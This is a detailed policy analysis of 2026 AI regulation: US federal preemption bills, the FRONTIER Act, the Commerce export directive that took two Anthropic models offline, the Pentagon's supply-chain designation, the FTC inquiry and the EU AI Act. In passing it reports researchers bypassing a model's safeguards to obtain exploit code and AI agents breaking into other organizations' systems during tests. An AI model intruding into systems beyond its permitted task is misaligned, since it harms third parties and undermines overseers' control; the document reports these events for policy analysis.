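On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Most of what it asked for would have restrained government rather than replaced state rules with federal ones. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would shield developers from lawsuits, preempt state laws on their liability, and avoid creating a new federal rulemaking agency. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that state lawmakers objected to losing the power to enforce safety and discrimination rules.

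The framework had no legal force and would have changed nothing until Congress passed a statute. Congress did not pass one. Republican leaders promised to work with Democrats on a national framework, which was sensible because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate.

On July 1, 2026, exactly a year after the Senate removed the moratorium, the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the statement describes a law like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

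EPIC is right that a policy statement can't override state law by itself. It explains how an agency reads the law, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A company could still cite the Federal Trade Commission's statement in court, and a judge might find its reasoning persuasive. The statement would help a company less against a frontier AI law than against Colorado's. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive business practices, and SB 53 forbids large developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, so it is hard to see how obeying one would violate the other. In late November the statement was still a proposal.

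### A three-year freeze in exchange for federal duties

The politics changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the change as most noticeable among administration officials, who had previously dismissed concerns about AI and national security. It became harder to argue that states should stop regulating frontier models and that the federal government didn't need to regulate them either.

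On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, a version circulated to find out who objects before a bill is introduced. The draft would have created federal duties on transparency and incident reporting, protected whistleblowers, and written CAISI, the government's testing center, into law. In exchange, it would have blocked states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could displace all three state frontier laws.

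The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, although two other Democrats had joined Trahan in supporting it, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock considered its safety provisions the best yet proposed in Congress, but thought the preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good unless its sponsors fixed it.

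The 203 state lawmakers who wrote on June 16 to oppose the freeze were also worried about its breadth. They predicted that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", Broadband Breakfast reports. Their concern is plausible because a company can raise preemption as a defense whenever a state sues it. If a state accused a chatbot company of harming a child, for example, the company might argue that the state was really regulating how it had trained its model. The freeze would last only three years, and this argument could delay the case for years even if the company eventually lost.

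Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, argued that federal preemption of state AI laws would require a bipartisan compromise, and that even this might not be enough. The reception of the June draft supports both points.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more members from each party. It separated the frontier rules from the larger package and dropped the three-year freeze, but it would still override state law.

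The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years, with affiliates included. Its definition of "large frontier developer" therefore differs from the one in the state laws, which use annual revenue alone. Under the bill, developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above theirs in this table.

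| Developers | Main duties added |
|---|---|
| Any company that trains a frontier model | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours; tell the police or another law enforcement agency within 24 hours if someone could die or be seriously hurt |
| Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent compliance auditor every year; register; send the government summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use |
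| Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The federal bill's spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers. A company that earned $60 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would need a safety framework under the bill, but it couldn't count as a large frontier developer in California. A company that earned $2 billion and spent $800 million on AI in the same period could count as one in California but wouldn't need a framework under the bill.

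Much of the bill closely follows the state laws. For example, its compliance audit rules on auditors' financial interests, access to documents and the contents of the report are nearly the same as Illinois's. In several respects, though, the bill is stricter than any of the state laws.

The largest difference from the state laws is that someone other than the developer would set the safety standard. Under the state laws, a developer can comply by following a weak framework that it wrote itself. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. For developers in the top tier, the licensed organization would also assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and would report at least every six months.

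The FRONTIER Act would also require reports of many more near misses. SB 53 counts unauthorized access to a model's weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone is injured or killed, and the bill has no such condition. If OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face while the bill was in force, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, though neither the bill nor SB 53 defines that term.

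Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, so a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million. Unlike California's civil penalties, these would also apply to small frontier developers. The US Attorney General could sue. Any state attorney general who opted in could also sue, unless a federal case over the same violation was already under way.

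Finally, the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop training, releasing or internally using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and normally gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In a sufficiently urgent case, the order can come first.
2. A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days.
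3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it, but only after making a new finding on the facts at that time.

A developer that broke an order could owe $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years. No state frontier law gives officials a power like this. The bill would also limit federal officials' power, including the president's, by making this process the only way for them to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

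The bill's strictness in practice would depend heavily on who ran the Commerce Department, because the Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary. An administration that disliked regulation could set weak minimum requirements or never issue an emergency order. The Under Secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, which would release some developers from their duties, but could not lower them to cover more developers. The bill also lacks the whistleblower protections of the June draft.

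### The state powers that section 9(b) would remove

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any requirement that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. All three would lose their safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident-reporting deadlines. Illinois would also lose its audit requirement, and New York and Illinois would probably lose their registration schemes, because the bill defines outside auditing to include registration as a condition of developing or releasing a model.

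States could still regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, decide which AI systems their own agencies buy, and pass laws that apply to businesses generally. The federal bill has no whistleblower protections, but state ones would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas where the bill would override state law.

The sponsors wanted a single national standard for developers. Obernolte promised "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). However, Section 9 is not very clear and would probably produce at least three disputes.

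One dispute is over the word "new". California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't new, because they were in force before Congress acted. A developer would reply that the section bars states from enforcing requirements as well as adopting them, which would make little sense if all existing laws were exempt. The summary from Trahan's office supports the developer's reading, but judges give a summary less weight than the section's text.

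The bill could also leave a gap in enforcement. The federal duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin a year after enactment at the earliest. Section 9 has no start date, so it would ordinarily apply as soon as the bill became law. If the word "new" didn't exempt SB 53, California's Attorney General would have to stop enforcing developers' frameworks before the federal government could start. The gap wouldn't affect transparency reports, because the federal duty to publish them has no delay.

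The third dispute could arise over a much stricter kind of law. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Read literally, section 9(b) might allow such a ban, because it isn't a disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. The same section would stop a state from asking a developer to describe its precautions, which is an odd result for a bill that is supposed to prevent conflicting state rules. A developer would surely argue that the ban was an obstacle to the federal system of emergency orders, and a court might agree.

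Section 9 also has no end date. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator, criticized a provision in the June draft by telling a panel in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The FRONTIER Act would take fewer subjects away from the states than that draft, but the restriction would last until Congress changed the law.

### A stricter state audit law

Suppose that after the federal duties begin, a state passes a law that demands more of auditors than Congress does. It requires two audits a year for every company that trains a frontier model and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor must judge both whether the company follows its safety framework and whether the framework is adequate, and must give the full report to the state's attorney general.

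One such company earned $800 million last year. Over three years it earned $2 billion and spent $3 billion on AI, which puts it in the middle tier of the federal bill.

Under section 9(b) as introduced, the state couldn't enforce its law. One federal audit a year would check only whether the company had followed its own framework. The state's attorney general could opt in to receive a redacted copy and could sue the company for violating the federal act, but couldn't demand the second audit, the judgment of adequacy or the full text. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements would be the main protection against a weak framework.

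If the federal law set only a minimum standard, the state law would stand, because it is stricter than the federal audit on all three points. The company would need two audits a year and could presumably design one of them to satisfy both governments. It would pay more, and it could fail an audit for having an inadequate framework.

The choice would matter less for the very largest developers, because a federally licensed organization would already judge their safeguards at least every six months. The state would therefore mainly gain the full report. A floor would make the most difference to companies in the middle tier.

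The comparison becomes harder if the state law is stricter in some ways and looser in others. Suppose it required two audits a year but let the auditor own shares in the company, which the federal bill forbids. Congress could make the company follow the stricter rule on each point, so that an auditor with no shares came twice a year, or have someone decide which law was more protective overall. The second approach would lead to much more litigation.

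### Trahan's rewrite and the new Congress

On November 19, 2026, 16 days after the midterm elections, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would turn section 9(b) into a floor. Broadband Breakfast reports that she hadn't released the full text by November 29, so the rule for comparing federal and state laws wasn't public.

According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the revised bill would also require more incident reports. Developers would face disclosure and audit duties over *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI to develop further models largely without people. Politico also reported that Trahan might go ahead without Obernolte, who hadn't yet agreed to the changes. He seems unlikely to agree readily, because he introduced the bill partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, and a floor would let every state add to the federal ones.

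The elections explain much of the change. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so from January 2027 Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority. In July she needed a Republican partner to have any chance of getting a bill through the Republican House, but she won't need one in the House in the new Congress. The Democrats who opposed the June draft will also have more influence over what reaches the floor.

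Even with every Democrat's support, a Democratic bill would still need four Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Trump, who ruled out federal AI regulation in October, could also veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate, and Democrats would be up to 31 votes short in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democratic control of both chambers would also protect the state laws, since a bill that only blocked them would have to pass both.

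Democrats hadn't settled how they would handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions, according to Lau and colleagues. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with Democratic and Republican chairs, already had more than two dozen House members. A caucus can help draft bills and find votes for them, but it can't send them to the floor.

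The state election results may matter sooner. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments, and they already controlled every state that had passed a frontier AI law. If even two or three of the six copied California, a federal ceiling on state rules would displace more laws and face opposition from more state officials. Developers facing more state rules might also want a federal law enough to accept a floor that states could exceed, though it would give them much less of the uniformity they seek.

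By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a record from September, shows only that the House referred H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. Republicans control both chambers until January and have one more chance to ban state laws, by attaching the ban to the year-end defense bill. However, the AI provisions that Lau and colleagues describe in the negotiations over that bill concern chip exports. H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Trahan would then have to introduce her version as a new bill, with or without Obernolte.

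## Federal orders and investigations aimed at single companies

While Congress debated general rules, federal officials used existing laws against individual AI developers. In 2026 the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, the Defense Department labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating several AI companies. The federal government could therefore still compel individual developers to act after President Trump revoked the federal reporting duty.

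### How Commerce took two models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received a government directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter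 to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and set no end date for the requirement.

The letter was an *export-control directive*, a Commerce Department order restricting who may receive a named technology. Export lawyers call it an "is-informed letter" because the department uses it to inform one company that it needs a license, which the published rules may not require of anyone else. It was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

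Under US export rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States has made an export, known as a *deemed export*, even if nothing crosses a border. If a chip company in San Jose shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, the law treats the company as having sent them to India. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so the same engineer could see the designs without a license once she had a green card.

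Anthropic therefore needed licenses for its own foreign employees as well as for customers abroad. Its business customers had a similar problem. The National Law Review warns that a foreign employee's indirect use of Fable 5 could also be a deemed export, even if the employee never logged in to an Anthropic product. For example, a Canadian employee of an Ohio company might ask a question of an internal help desk built on the model.

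The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including American citizens, who could still legally use them. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. He left Fable 5 restricted even though it had the stronger safeguards, perhaps because many more people could use it. Commerce withdrew all the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access on July 1.

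### Why Commerce acted, and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the controls were necessary, but he cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, linked the government's closer oversight of new models to the same concern, naming China and Russia.

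Anthropic later said the order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic thought this was a poor reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It called the bypass narrow and said that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the exploit code. If so, restricting Fable 5 denied China's military little that it couldn't already get from a Chinese company. Anthropic also argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new frontier model releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases,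 but wanted a statute to set out the process.

Anthropic was defending its own product with its own tests. It also said that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing center, agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong, but CAISI had stopped publishing evaluations that outsiders could check. Accounts also differ on what the Amazon researchers found. Anthropic described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, cites public reports of a method that gave access to the model's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities.

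The government had a reasonable case for acting before it knew which description was right. Anthropic said Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, so a bypass that unlocked those abilities in Fable 5 would have been serious. That risk justifies a short suspension better than 18 days without a public explanation.

### What Anthropic agreed to

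While the models were offline, Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for danger. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

According to Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Anthropic's own list of commitments also included giving designated officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and providing staff and computing power for joint research.

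These promises carry no legal penalty of their own, but the company made them to the Commerce Department, which had just taken Anthropic's newest models offline and could send another letter. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Trump's order on voluntary testing disclaimed mandatory licensing, but the disclaimer didn't limit Commerce's export powers.

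OpenAI changed its plans too, delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and first releasing it to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". OpenAI might have feared a letter of its own, but it also said it was helping to develop the testing process under Trump's order, so it might have agreed to the delay anyway.

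### Doubts about Commerce's authority

Mayer Brown's analysis raises two main legal doubts about the directive. One is whether using a model over the internet is an export. Fable 5's users sent requests to computers that ran the model and got answers back, but they never received the model itself. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the customer doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought Commerce lacked it.

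The license requirement's geographic scope is also in doubt, because Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country while relying partly on a regulation about military intelligence in specific countries, including China and Russia. His other legal basis, a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, seems a better fit for a worldwide restriction. But that power still doesn't settle whether remote access is an export.

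Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Commerce then withdrew the controls, which left little for a court to block and made a ruling on these questions less likely. If its theory is right, Commerce could restrict almost any AI service that foreigners use online.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic began earlier and had a different cause. The department started using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous weapons, and the department objected.

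On February 27 and March 3, 2026, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. They also told every federal agency to stop using its products and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

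In the California case, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked one designation on August 27. According to MeriTalk, she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, but the department could still choose another AI vendor by lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the department could reasonably fear Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law concerned its conduct, not its motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute didn't cover a contractor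 that enforced its restrictions honestly and openly, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

As a result, the department can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in defense work, but other federal agencies can still buy it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending when he wrote on November 20.

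The designation binds contractors, but it isn't a rule on catastrophic risk. It does nothing to make Claude safer, and it penalizes a developer for restricting what customers can do with a model. According to *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* in the National Law Review, the government could use the same power against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. A ban on helping terrorists make pathogens is unlikely to cause such a conflict, but a developer that wants to limit military hacking now has a reason to leave that limit out of its contracts.

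### The FTC's investigation

The FTC opened its inquiry in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30. The inquiry followed several incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into other organizations' systems during tests. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, an independent research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to analyze such incidents. Including METR could make outside researchers warier of analyzing them.

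On October 14, the same day that eight states sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety for minors, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On October 26 it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. An FTC spokesperson told her that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, without naming them.

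The FTC can ask a federal court to enforce its demands, but those demands only require the companies to answer questions and hand over documents. To go further, the FTC would have to show that a company's conduct was deceptive, as a false claim about safeguards could be, or unfair. Unfairness generally requires substantial harm to consumers that they couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits didn't outweigh. That standard is hard to apply to an agent that hacked another business during a test and never affected the developer's own customers.

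FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable if their instructions to agents in cybersecurity tests lead to hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. He also said that logs showed the agents following instructions, not acting on their own. If so, the companies would be easier to hold responsible, but the incidents would be weaker evidence of models escaping human control.

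Ferguson also helps lead the White House task force that told developers to report incidents immediately, so those reports go to a group that includes the official investigating the industry.

By November 4 the FTC had taken no formal action against either company and had given no date for the testimony. Anthropic warned investors that the inquiry could be expensive and force it to change its models' design. If the FTC does bring cases, they could eventually lead to a general standard. Its past cases against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect customers' data give other companies an idea of what it considers reasonable. The FTC would probably need to bring several cases on AI testing before developers could rely on them in the same way.

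### Whether one-company orders make Washington the main venue

The June directive meets all four tests for a binding obligation. It required a license, applied to a named company, carried penalties and was in force for 18 days. The Export Control Reform Act allows a fine of up to $1 million for a willful violation, which is also the maximum civil penalty under California's SB 53. But it also allows up to 20 years in prison for individuals.

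Washington is ahead of the states in legal force and speed. One federal letter led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide within hours, three days after their release. SB 53 gives California no power to take a model off the market. If the test for the main venue is which government can stop a dangerous model, Washington is a reasonable choice.

But another developer could learn very little from Lutnick's letter about how to avoid one, including how serious a bypass has to be or which safeguards would satisfy Commerce. Anthropic has proposed scoring bypasses on how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could use them in an attack, and how easy they are to discover. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease of discovery, since it essentially consisted of asking the model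 to read some code and fix the flaws. Even with agreed scores, officials would have to decide what total justifies a ban.

Export controls are also a poor tool for making models safer, because they restrict who can use a model, not what it can do. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, Fable 5 could have stayed online for every American, including criminals. The most practical way for a developer to prepare for a similar letter is to build a nationality check, which would not fix a weak safeguard.

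The FRONTIER Act would also let the Commerce Secretary stop a single developer by emergency order, but under criteria that apply to all developers.

| | Commerce's letter of June 2026 | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | No specific risk stated | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| What it restricts | Foreigners' access without a license | Training, release or internal use |
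| Warning | None; immediate effect | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, except in urgent cases |
| Length | "Until further notice" | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time with new written findings |
| Ways to contest it | License application or lawsuit | Hearing, with a decision within 30 days of the request |

If Anthropic described the bypass accurately, Commerce would have struggled to justify an emergency order under the bill. It might still have sent an export letter based on the threat of foreign espionage instead of catastrophic risk.

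General criteria would also make it easier to tell whether officials treat companies equally. Anthropic told investors to expect disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. Judge Lin's finding of retaliation gives Anthropic's claim some support, but that finding concerned the Pentagon, and the FTC has also sent document demands to OpenAI. There is no comparable finding about the Commerce directive, but without a published standard, outsiders can't compare Commerce's treatment of Fable 5 with its treatment of a competitor's model.

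Federal orders are therefore more forceful than state rules, and perhaps more immediate in effect, but they don't make Washington the main source of safety rules. The Commerce Department could change that without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that the department could use an existing category for newly controlled technologies to publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. Every developer would then know in advance which models needed a license, but the rule would still cover only exports and would face the same dispute over remote access.

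## European Union duties on American developers

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on any company that supplies a general-purpose model in Europe, even if the company has no office there. The EU has had a public threshold for its strictest AI rules since 2025, whereas the US Commerce Department has never published one for the models its export letters might cover.

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Being based in the US therefore doesn't exempt a developer, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A free service counts if the company offers it as part of its business. For example, a San Francisco developer that opens the free version of its chatbot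 to users in Spain has placed the underlying model on the EU market and is bound by the Act. It must also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with its obligations there.

The developer could avoid these duties by keeping the model out of Europe and giving up its customers there. Keeping the model out of California wouldn't exempt it from that state's SB 53, because the law defines a frontier developer by the models it has trained.

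### What the Act requires

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a developer must:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
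- publish a summary of the content it used for training

Little of this concerns catastrophic risk. The duties that do are in Article 55 and apply only to models with *systemic risk*. Article 51, reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, defines these as models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the usual US threshold. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* lists factors it can consider, including how many people use the model, how autonomously it works and which tools it can access. This power to designate smaller models partly answers Governor Newsom's objection that SB 1047 overlooked dangerous small models.

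Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission when its model qualifies. Article 55 then adds four duties:

1. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
2. Assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks from the model's development and use.
3. Track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay".
4. Protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

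The second duty is the most demanding. Under SB 53, a large developer has to follow its own safety framework. Article 55 requires developers to mitigate the risks, so the Commission could fault a developer that had fully followed a weak framework. In this respect the EU's law is closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53. But the EU's law doesn't define how much risk is too much, and a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission before releasing a model.

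The EU also defines harm more broadly than the states do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. The EU's definition of a *serious incident* includes serious harm to property, with no billion-dollar minimum, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. If a model broke into a hospital's servers and copied patient records without injuring anyone, its developer would probably have to tell the AI Office, but California's narrower definition would probably not cover the break-in.

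### The Code of Practice

A developer can't tell from phrases such as "adequate level of cybersecurity" exactly what it must do. The Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on July 10, 2025, is meant to supply the details. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last concerns systemic risk. Under that chapter, a developer writes a safety framework, gives it to the AI Office along with a report on each covered model, and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines. These range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

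Signing the Code is voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it presumably objected to the other two. Meta refused to sign any of it, which its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, announced on LinkedIn on July 18, 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. Kroet (2025) reports that Meta thought the Code would restrict innovation.

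Meta still has to obey the Act, but it lost an easy way to prove that it does. Signatories can demonstrate compliance by following the Code, while other companies have to show the Commission "alternative adequate means". Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Signing doesn't give them immunity, however, and only compliance with a formal European standard creates a legal presumption that a developer has met its duties.

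The Code therefore differs from the voluntary agreements in Washington, even though many of the same companies signed both. A company that leaves the Code is still bound by Article 55 and has to explain to the Commission how else it complies, whereas one that leaves the White House accord has no remaining federal safety duty.

### Dates and fines

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Because no one could impose a penalty during that first year, the duties weren't yet binding by the test used for US rules. The California legislature passed SB 53 more than a year after the EU passed its Act, but SB 53's penalties became enforceable seven months sooner.

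Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act, according to the European Commission (2025). This gives developers limited relief, because they replace their leading models several times a year and every replacement has to comply immediately.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the main duties for general-purpose models. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) confirms that those duties have applied since August 2025 and the power to impose fines since August 2026.

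The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California.

The maximum fine is never less than €15 million, which matters more for small companies. A startup with €50 million in turnover that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and offered it in the EU would have the same safety duties there as Google, and could be fined up to 30% of its turnover. SB 53 wouldn't apply to the startup, because its model is below California's threshold.

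In extreme cases, the Commission can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The EU and California compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue test | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue |
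| Who receives the safety documents | The AI Office gets technical documentation on request, and frameworks and model reports from developers that follow the Code's safety chapter | The public gets the framework and transparency reports; the Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of risk from internal use |
| What is public | A summary of training content; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to manage risk | The safety framework and a transparency report for each new model, with justified redactions |
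| Internal use | Probably covered if the developer uses the model in the EU | Risk summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power to take a model off the market | Yes | No |

Regulators can get more information from developers under EU law than under California's SB 53, but the public gets less. The AI Office can ask for details that SB 53 does not entitle any Californian official to see. Confidentiality rules cover what a developer sends under Article 55, so a journalist in Brussels may learn more about a model's catastrophic risks from the documents that California makes the company publish.

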